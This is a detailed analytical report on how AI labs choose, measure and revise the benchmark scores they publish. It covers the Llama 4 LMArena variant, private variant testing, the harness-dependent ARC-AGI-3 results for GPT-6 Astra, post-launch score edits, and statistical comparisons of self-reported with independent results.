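Even this page needs careful reading. It ranks LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, from the Chinese company Meituan, as the model whose claimed performance most exceeds the outside evidence. But the page's breakdown shows that Meituan's scores are for repairing software and solving algorithm problems, while the outside evidence is for web and visual coding. Meituan may have exaggerated, or the model may be worse at building web pages than at the tasks Meituan reported. None of the ten models in the breakdown, all of which LLM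 Stats considers risky, has both company scores and outside evidence for the same type of coding. LLM Stats describes its results as "risk signals, not accusations", which is fair, but a reader who saw only the ranking might well take it as an accusation.

### Departures, history and current names

Outsiders are usually better than company pages at recording who has left. Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment to the board in a notice that quoted the new director, but after Kreps resigned, the company page just listed one fewer name. It showed new readers the six remaining directors, but not that a seventh had just left or that the Trust had a seat to fill. That information came from Kreps, and loops explained what it meant for control of the board.

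Companies do announce some departures, especially when they come with good news. Cuéllar left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic's notice about the new job states this clearly, but it is mostly about Cuéllar's career and includes little about the Trust's loss of a member. Kahn's article puts the move in the context of the Trust's other changes, including the seat that was still vacant in October. That history would be hard to reconstruct from the company page, which Anthropic overwrites.

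Company pages are better than third-party profiles for current names, because a company knows at once when its board changes. In June, Anthropic's page correctly listed all six directors and all three trustees. Five weeks earlier, The Information had published a list that included four former trustees. Anthropic's older notices are less useful for checking current names. A copy of the Bernanke notice from October still listed Cuéllar as a trustee.

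Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, it has to report directors' resignations promptly, so outsiders should matter less as a source on directors. That rule doesn't cover trustees. If a trustee resigns and Anthropic doesn't announce it, the public may still have to rely on the trustee, a reporter or someone who notices that a name has gone from the company's page.

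## How a published benchmark score is chosen, measured and revised

A database that copies a lab's score also reflects the lab's choices about how to measure and present it. Before publishing a score in a launch post, the lab chooses the benchmark, the version of the model, the harness, the effort setting, how many attempts to count and which rival models to include for comparison. Each choice can make the model look better without the lab saying anything false.

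### Choosing the benchmarks

Suppose two models are equally good, and luck decides which one scores slightly higher on any given benchmark. Over 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten. If each lab publishes only the benchmarks where its own model leads, each launch post will show that lab's model winning every comparison, even though all the scores are accurate.

Labs differ a great deal in which benchmarks they publish. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark in the launch announcements that 11 developers, including Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in 2025. The announcements covered 139 model releases, 112 of which highlighted at least one benchmark, and mentioned 231 benchmarks in all. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and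 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most common, the competition mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. Someone comparing two models from different labs may therefore find few tests in common.

Some of this variety is harmless. A model that makes images needs different tests from one that writes code, and a benchmark from late 2025 had little time to appear twice. The researchers counted what labs highlighted rather than what they ran, so the study doesn't show how many poor results the labs held back. It also leaves out system cards, which often contain more results. But labs clearly have a lot of freedom to choose which results to highlight, and there are few shared tests they feel obliged to include.

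Labs also write their own tests. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used on its own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. When a company designs a test around the work it trained a model to do, the model tends to score well. Designing such a test can be sensible, since the company may know what its customers need, but outsiders often can't run it.

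In a 5 September 2026 copy of its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI labels eight of the 40 rows of results "internal", and 13 rows give no score for any other company's model. OpenAI explains three of those gaps, all on biology and chemistry tests, by saying that Anthropic's Fable models refused most of the questions. The post also includes some tests on which Astra loses to a competitor, such as HLE, where it scores well below Fable 5.1.

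A lab can also choose what to call the ability a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". A reader who looks only at the headings could mistake a coding score for evidence of a broader ability.

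Labs seem to keep citing a benchmark after researchers question its quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). More than 60% of that year's mentions of HLE in launch announcements came after the estimate.

### Choosing the version of the model

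In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. One of its main claims for Maverick was a rating of 1417 on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena or Arena), a site where people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess. That rating put Maverick in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

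But *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later paper on the models, notes that the 1417 belonged to an "experimental chat" version. Meta had not released that version. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena added the downloadable version of Maverick, it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

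Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its announcement, which the programmer Willison (2025) preserved along with LMArena's response, credits the score to "an experimental chat version". The name under which Meta submitted the model also ended in "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, but that readers weren't told the result didn't apply to the free version. LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

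Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. In January 2026 its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account deserves some caution because he was openly critical of Meta by then, but it fits what LMArena had already found.

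A lab can also test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. Chatbot Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of versions they didn't release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site's main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had ten between January and March. Meta's total was 43 including a separate leaderboard for images.

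Even if all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would differ, because each score depends on which users voted and what they asked. If these random errors follow a normal distribution, each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 47%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores would be about two standard deviations too high, and a lab that published only that score would overstate its model by that much, even if every vote was genuine.

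To estimate how much this matters, the researchers submitted the same model to the site twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so 20 points could move a model up several places. But 20 points is unlikely to explain much of the gap between second place and 32nd, most of which probably came from tuning the experimental version to please voters.

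Real variants aren't identical, so a lab that tests many of them also has more chances of finding one that voters really prefer. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The researchers also simulated the benefit of private testing, but those results are less useful because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

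Most of the researchers behind the paper worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena disputed many of their findings. Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity to test, and that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation in their simulation arbitrarily. It also objected that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so the difference between their scores was just noise. That is correct, but a developer that can pick the highest of many scores benefits from this noise.

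The platform itself estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. This is plausible, because votes cast after the developer has picked its model are not affected by the selection. If the first 3,000 votes put a model 11 points too high, another 3,000 would reduce the error to roughly 5.5. The leaderboard rating should therefore become more accurate over time, but a lab that quotes it on release day does so when the error is probably largest, and that number stays in the launch post.

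Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. It also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which would prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. Willison was still disappointed, because the unpublished scores would help people judge how good a developer is at building useful models. His objection holds even if the selection error disappears, because people still couldn't tell whether a lab had tested 27 models to get one good one or had submitted only one.

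### Harness, effort and number of attempts

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the full results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
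|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, so its scores are useful for comparing models on equal terms. The interface provides everything needed to solve each game, but the model has to select what to record in its notes for later. The Provider Adapter instead uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, which carry Astra's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and compress the conversation when it gets too long. The score with this adapter shows how well Astra can do with the memory tools its developer built for it.

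Both results are real. The 99.9% is more relevant to a programmer who builds a product with OpenAI's features. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with a rival, unless the rival also had its developer's tools. The harness mattered far more than the effort setting. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort with the standard harness, and it cost less to run.

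OpenAI's launch post gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 99.9% and explains in a note that OpenAI used its own harness. The same row gives 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure came from the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW admits in the article that it had repeated the mismatched comparison in its own launch coverage. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. On launch day, Buntz (2026) reported both of Astra's results and the harness used for each in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

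It would also be fair to give both models the better harness. Soon after the launch, a commenter on Hacker News quoted a note in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would then score about 30%. The note isn't in the copy of the post from 5 September, and one forum comment is weak evidence that it ever was. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the rival in the row, is listed at 30.2%. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so a row with a custom harness for each model might show hardly any difference.

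OpenAI also says under its tables that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". This probably explains why the ARC-AGI-3 result rose from 98.6% in the draft post that journalists received before the launch to 99.9% in the published version. The first figure is Astra's score at the max setting with the adapter, and the second is its score at the high setting. Taking the best of six settings is a milder version of testing 27 variants. If all six were equally good, the best score would be about 1.3 standard deviations too high on average.

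An older case involved both effort and the version of the model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding. No other model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. OpenAI had also changed the model before release, and an employee said the released version was optimised more for everyday use and speed. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for a run with less computing power. So the 25% was probably accurate for a model and an amount of computing power that customers never got.

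The number of attempts is easier to explain because labs often state it. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. OpenAI put the single-attempt scores in its table, which is more useful to most readers because someone with a real problem may not be able to tell which of four answers is right. A lab that compared its own model's four-attempt score with a rival's single-attempt score would gain 11 to 13 points on this benchmark.

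Smaller settings, such as the instructions a model receives, can also affect its score. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, where unrequested edits count as failures, OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". OpenAI says the instruction resembles one in its coding product Codex and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. Customers may therefore get similar results if they use Codex, but may not if they write their own instructions. Even with this instruction, Astra scored slightly below Fable 5 on both versions of the benchmark.

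Scores also depend on how the tester connects to the model. The developer MiniMax, cited by Epoch AI, reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark depending on which programming interface the tester used. Other settings make less difference than people might expect. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of the answers on GPQA Diamond, a science test, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, the variation could have been chance.

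Technical problems can change which questions count toward a score. OpenAI tested o3 and a smaller model on only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis raised Llama 4 Scout's score on its index from 36 to 43 after it began accepting an answer format it had previously marked wrong. The model hadn't changed, and in this case the independent tester's first score was misleading.

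### Finding figures for rival models

A lab knows its own model much better than anyone else's. It may spend weeks finding a harness that suits its model and then test a rival's model with the default settings, without intending to be unfair. The lab can avoid that problem by copying the rival's published score, but that score may come from a different test set-up.

The notes to the Astra post show that scores in a single column can come from different methods. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional and graded them with another OpenAI model. On BenchCAD, the Claude scores reflect three changes Anthropic made to the benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the benchmark's creators ran the Claude models. On two other benchmarks, the scores listed under "Fable" belong to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

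Most of these choices are defensible, and some helped the rival. For example, when Fable 5.1 refused a question on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5 instead of counting the refusal as a failure. But a reader who skips the notes will assume that all the models were tested in the same way.

### How the Astra figures changed after the launch

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared copies in the Internet Archive and found that several scores had changed in between. OpenAI first blamed the withdrawal on a software bug, then on an internet outage. It later said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores.

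The table combines Forlini's findings with the copy of the post from 5 September.

| Result | First published | Later figures that Forlini found | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
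| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83.0% |
| Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The most striking change was to Astra's hallucination rate. The test is private and seems to measure how often a model makes misleading claims about its own abilities. The rate was still 4.2% in the archived copy from 3:11 p.m. By 5:20 p.m., when most people could finally open the post, it had dropped to 2%. It was back at 4.2% by the time Forlini's article appeared the following evening.

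Sol's rate fell and rose at the same times as Astra's, which suggests that OpenAI changed something about the test or the grading instead of rerunning Astra until it got a better number. The change still made Astra look better relative to Sol, whose rate was about three times Astra's in the original figures and nearly five times Astra's in the temporary ones.

On FrontierMath, Astra stayed at 97.6% while its rivals' scores fell and then recovered. Fable 5.1's drop of nearly ten points was probably only four problems, since the benchmark is small and all the published scores are close to whole numbers of problems out of 41. Forlini says labs usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards, and OpenAI has not said publicly where the 78% came from.

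Some of the changes did not favour OpenAI. Both Claude models gained nearly two points on HealthBench Professional, where OpenAI had run the tests itself. Sol's higher score on the internal version of ExploitBench also made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be "our best estimate of available model performance". This is a reasonable explanation for a change of 0.2 points in coding, but a less convincing one for the published hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day.

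Outside experts disagreed about how suspicious to be. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a lab can quickly rerun its tests under different conditions to get better scores, which helps its marketing. They also complained that the system card gives hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because the model, the harness and the grading often keep changing in the last days before a launch.

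TNW thinks the changes went mostly in OpenAI's favour. Three of the five benchmarks changed in ways that made Astra look better against other models, and two in ways that made it look worse. Five benchmarks are far too few to prove a pattern. The two large changes in Astra's favour had disappeared by 5 September, which would be odd if OpenAI had set out to inflate its results. Carelessness seems more likely. But the more flattering figures were online when many journalists and customers first read the post, and those readers had no way of knowing that the numbers had changed.

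Different readers could also see different results on the same day. The table of academic results in a Dutch copy of the post from 10 September differs from the one in the English copy of five days earlier. Opus 5's score on GPQA Diamond is 93.2% instead of 93.7%, and Astra's 57.2% is missing from the row for HLE with tools. In the Filipino version, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is 99%. OpenAI probably updated the translations separately, but a journalist who quoted the Dutch page accurately would seem to have made a mistake.

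### What a correction note should contain

Chen told Forlini that companies should have to report what has changed about a test when they revise a score. OpenAI eventually did some of this for Sol's result on the internal version of ExploitBench. The 5 September copy of the post includes a note that illustrates what a correction needs and what labs tend to leave out.

| What the note should state | What OpenAI's note states |
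|---|---|
| The date and time of each change | Nothing |
| The old score and the new one | Both 5.5% and 11.5% |
| What differed between the two runs | The lower score came from a run with a limit of 300 turns, and the higher one from a run that hit fewer limits |
| Why the lab prefers the score it now shows | Nothing; it says real customers would not face the 300-turn limit, which is a reason to prefer the other score |
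| Whether the lab made the same change for every model in the row | Nothing about Astra's 39.0% |
| Which claims elsewhere in the post depend on the score | Nothing |

The missing reason matters because OpenAI had given Forlini a different account a day earlier. It said then that the 11.5% reflected a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy, so it was considering going back to 5.5%. According to the note, the 5.5% is the unrealistic figure. Both statements could be true if each run differed from the commercial product in its own way, but a reader can't tell which score is closer to what a customer would have got.

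A lab should also say who ran the test, especially when it revises a rival's score. If OpenAI had explained that it had rerun Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, or that it had copied a number from the wrong row of a leaderboard, nobody would have needed to guess at its motives. Such a note takes a few minutes to write, and the staff who make the change already have the information.

When labs revise a score, they should keep the old one visible, even if it was an error. OpenAI removed the earlier numbers when it corrected Astra's HealthBench results in the system card. The launch post of 5 September lists 63.4% for HealthBench Professional, while the corrected card lists 64.7%. If the original card had the same figure as the post, it understated Astra's score by 1.3 points, and the correction removed the evidence of that from the card.

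## How far labs' own scores differ from independent ones

Labs usually report higher scores for their models than outsiders get, as one would expect given the many ways labs can make a score look better. The gap depends heavily on the test. It is about one point on a well-known set of science questions, averages about five points across a mixed group of benchmarks, and can be far larger on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools.

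The reporting gap is the self-reported score minus the independent score for the same model and benchmark. If a lab reports 80% and an outside tester gets 77%, the gap is 3 points.

Three projects have looked for differences between labs' own scores and independent ones, and their results seem to conflict. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight leading models on GPQA Diamond with its own measurements and found no statistically significant gap for any of them. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, matched 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores and found the self-reported scores 5.0 points higher on average. Reuel and colleagues looked at 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, and found that the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of them.

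All three findings can be right, because Epoch AI's method could not have detected a small gap, SPAR's average covers a wider range of tests, and Reuel and colleagues counted disagreements in both directions, including disagreements between two outside evaluators.

### A small excess on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each developer and compared its own score with the one in the developer's launch material.

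| Model | Self-reported | Epoch AI | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

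The Mistral figure doesn't belong in a comparison of self-reported scores. Mistral had not published a GPQA result, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

Epoch AI tested each model separately, but the gaps in the table can also be tested together. Without Mistral, the seven gaps average +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and six of them are positive. A paired t-test compares the average gap with its uncertainty, which is 1.0 ÷ √7, or about 0.38 points. The average is about 3.0 times that uncertainty. If labs' scores were no higher than Epoch AI's in general, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from 0.2 to 2.1 points.

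Epoch AI's own test did not detect this excess because it required a much larger gap. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a single model's gap had to exceed about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. A gap of 5 points, SPAR's average, would not have been significant for five of the seven models.

Those standard errors mostly measure how much a model's score might change if the benchmark had a different set of 198 questions. That matters for judging how good the model is at science in general. But the lab and Epoch AI used the same questions, so if those questions happen to suit a model, both scores go up and the gap between them stays the same.

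The remaining noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark and averages the results. For a model that scores 84.5%, the standard error is at most 2.6 points for a single run and at most about 0.6 points for an average of 16. The lab's figure may come from fewer runs and be noisier. Still, the seven gaps in the table are too similar in size for Epoch AI's standard errors to describe them well. If each gap varied by 2 to 3 points, they would be this similar only about 1% of the time.

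This is still thin evidence. It covers one benchmark and seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. The result also depends on leaving Mistral out. There is a good reason to exclude it, but including it lowers the average gap to +0.7, which is no longer statistically significant. If the direction of each gap were random, at least six of the seven would still point the same way one time in eight.

A lab's score can be one point higher than Epoch AI's without any exaggeration. Epoch AI tests every model with an empty system prompt and the default randomness setting, while a lab can use whatever settings suit its own model. Epoch AI also considered whether labs had asked each question many times and submitted the most common answer, and found no evidence of it.

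The true gap could also be larger than the measured one, because outside testers often know the lab's score before they finish. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how testers who reach a model through another company's servers have to experiment until they can replicate known scores. If a lab has reported 70%, a tester who gets 60% will look for a bug, while one who gets 69% will probably stop there. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it makes the final scores agree more than independent measurements would.

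GPQA Diamond is also becoming a poor benchmark for finding gaps between labs' scores and independent ones, because models now score near the maximum and a lab can't overstate a true score of 95% by more than five points. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, measured five models for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and all scored between 90% and 96%.

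In October 2024, Anthropic reported a score of 65% on this benchmark for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI thinks different test settings explain the gap, but it couldn't identify which ones because labs often don't publish their prompt or temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's answers are).

### What the five-point average includes

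SPAR's 95% confidence interval for the average gap is 3.51 to 6.55 points, well above the interval for the seven GPQA results. A minority of large gaps pulls up the average, so a typical pair probably differs by less than 5 points. SPAR's interval may be too narrow because one model can appear in several pairs, and those pairs aren't independent evidence if its developer used a generous test set-up throughout.

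The project found no significant difference in accuracy between American and Chinese labs. The p-value was 0.29, meaning that if the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large 29% of the time. This is evidence against Chinese labs exaggerating far more than American ones, but a sample this small could miss a modest difference.

The project's pages disagree on some figures. The home page gives that p-value of 0.29, along with 447 models and 291 benchmarks. Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, gives 0.13, 449 models and 350 benchmarks, but refers to "400+ benchmarks" further up the same page. The pages may date from different stages of the work, and they agree on the 194 pairs and the average gap of 5.0 points. More strangely, *How We Built This* calls a gap of 0.2 points typical of the overall average, which is 25 times larger. These discrepancies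 don't overturn the main result, but they are a reason not to put much weight on its decimals.

There are at least four reasons why SPAR's average could be so much higher than the gap on GPQA Diamond.

The mix of benchmarks probably helps explain why Epoch AI's result differs from SPAR's. GPQA Diamond is among the simplest tests to run, because the tester only sends a question with four possible answers and reads the letter the model picks. Other benchmarks involve tools, long answers or a second AI model that grades the results, and each of these adds another way for two testers' methods to differ. If half the pairs came from simple tests with an average gap of 1 point and half from complicated ones with an average gap of 9, the overall average would be 5. Those proportions are invented, but they show that the two results don't contradict each other.

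Many pairs may also compare different test set-ups. The project checked whether the prompts, tools and scoring matched. Where the sources didn't say, it used an AI model to judge, often with very little information. Small differences in set-up can change scores a lot. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The prompt only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, but scores were 5–10% lower without it. An outsider who didn't know about the prompt could have found a gap as large as SPAR's average and blamed Z.ai for it.

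Outside tests can also go wrong, and their mistakes nearly always lower the score, because a technical fault rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open-weight models returned empty or cut-off answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. These problems were worse for newer models, which people most want to test quickly. Strict formatting rules can also lower scores. In Epoch AI's tests, three older models scored only 13–15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they didn't write their answers in the required form.

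Crashes probably explain only a little of SPAR's average, though, because most of its independent scores came from Artificial Analysis. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company retries a failed question up to 30 times, reviews any that still fail, and doesn't publish results with persistent problems. The company's standard settings could matter more. For example, it limits models without a reasoning mode to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, while a lab may allow its own model more.

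The choice of models and scores could also affect the average. When a lab publishes a score because it is high, the score is often partly luck, so an outsider's repeat will tend to be lower even with an identical set-up. This effect should be small on a long test with fixed questions, but it is larger when a test has few tasks or the model's results vary a lot between runs.

The project audited itself and found that its method for choosing between versions of a model was biased towards those with reasoning, which could push the average either way. It also excluded pairs of scores whose gap was more than three standard deviations from the average gap for that benchmark. This was meant to catch data-entry errors, but it would also remove the worst real exaggerations.

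Most of these causes raise the lab's score above the independent one even when both are reported accurately. Exaggeration therefore accounts for only an unknown part of the 5.0-point difference.

### How often organisations disagree

Reuel and colleagues gathered a much larger collection of results, but few can be checked against each other. Of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party. A developer and an outsider had both reported on just 180 combinations, close to SPAR's 194 pairs. Anyone studying reporting gaps currently has a few hundred cases at most, and the two projects' cases probably overlap, since both drew on Artificial Analysis and LLM Stats.

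The paper gives two figures for how often scores diverge, and they look hard to reconcile. It counts scores as divergent when they differ by more than 5% of a metric's range, or 5 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. Scores diverged in 7.2% of the combinations with several reporters, and in 94 of 181 "metric groups", or 51.9%. The paper introduces the second figure with the word "equivalently", but the two percentages have different denominators.

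About 900 combinations (1.8%) have several reporters, and about 65 of those (7.2%) count as diverging. A metric group is narrower than a combination, because the organisations must have reported the same part of the benchmark with the same scoring rule. There were only 181 of these groups, so even if each belonged to a different combination, more than 700 of the 900 combinations would contain no directly comparable scores. For instance, one organisation might have reported the result for a whole test and another the result for its algebra questions. Such combinations apparently count as not diverging, which is the most likely reason the 7.2% is so low.

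The 94 diverging groups can fit into about 65 combinations because one benchmark can have several metrics. Of the 181 combinations that could be compared, at least 65, or 36%, diverged. The 36% figure is a much better guide than 7.2% to how often two organisations disagree when they report the same measurement.

Differences between published scores don't show how often labs inflate their own. One of the most extreme differences doesn't involve the developer's score. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models under one name. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% on Artificial Analysis. LLM Stats mostly collected developers' own figures at the time, so the independent score may well have been the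 higher one.

The collection probably contains many such mix-ups. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each type and found that their software had matched 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. They warn that a wrong match can create a false disagreement, while a missed match can hide that two organisations tested the same thing.

The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a mathematics test with 30 problems, two extra correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points, enough to count as a divergence. Disagreement seems rare on MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions. Of the 166 models with results from several organisations, six had scores that diverged.

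### Missing test settings

Readers could explain more of these gaps if testers published their settings. Reuel and colleagues found that most results lacked two basic settings, the temperature (missing from 93.9%) and the maximum length of an answer (missing from 95.6%). None of the results on agent benchmarks included the test plan or the limits on the agent, such as how many steps it could take.

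For the 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. The zero probably exaggerates the difference, because a lab may have given a setting in a footnote to its system card that nobody copied into the database. But people who compare models usually start from such databases, so the information is missing where they need it.

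*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes how hard it can be to work out afterwards how a test was run. The project began when two reports gave different scores for what seemed to be the same model on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An afternoon spent checking both reports and the benchmark's files did not reveal the cause. One tester had used the official software for running the agent and the other had used custom software, and the official version had changed in the meantime. The project then scored 12 papers on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for four on older question-and-answer benchmarks. The sample is small, but the agent papers disclosed less even though agent tests have more settings to describe.

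Test settings also differ between developers. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had published on 148 benchmarks. On 38 of the benchmarks, about a quarter, they couldn't resolve differences in how developers had run the test. When they removed those 38, rankings based on the remaining scores became slightly better at predicting how models would rank on benchmarks held back from the calculation, with the correlation rising from 0.79 to 0.81. The removal also changed the mix of subjects, so mismatched settings may not be the only reason for the improvement.

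### Larger differences on agent tasks

The harness matters especially for agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the task-by-task results teams submitted to SWE-bench Verified. The same model's score varied by as much as 29.8 points between harnesses, more than the spread among the top 30 entries. No harness was best for every model. The top agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and failed the same 51, so their scores can differ only on the other 164.

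Even a careful attempt to repeat a test can produce a very different score. The developers of OpenSWE-32B, an open-weight coding model, reported that it solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) retested the downloaded model with the same temperature, context length and step limit, and with the harness configuration obtained directly from OpenSWE's developers. The model solved 44.0% of a 100-task subset.

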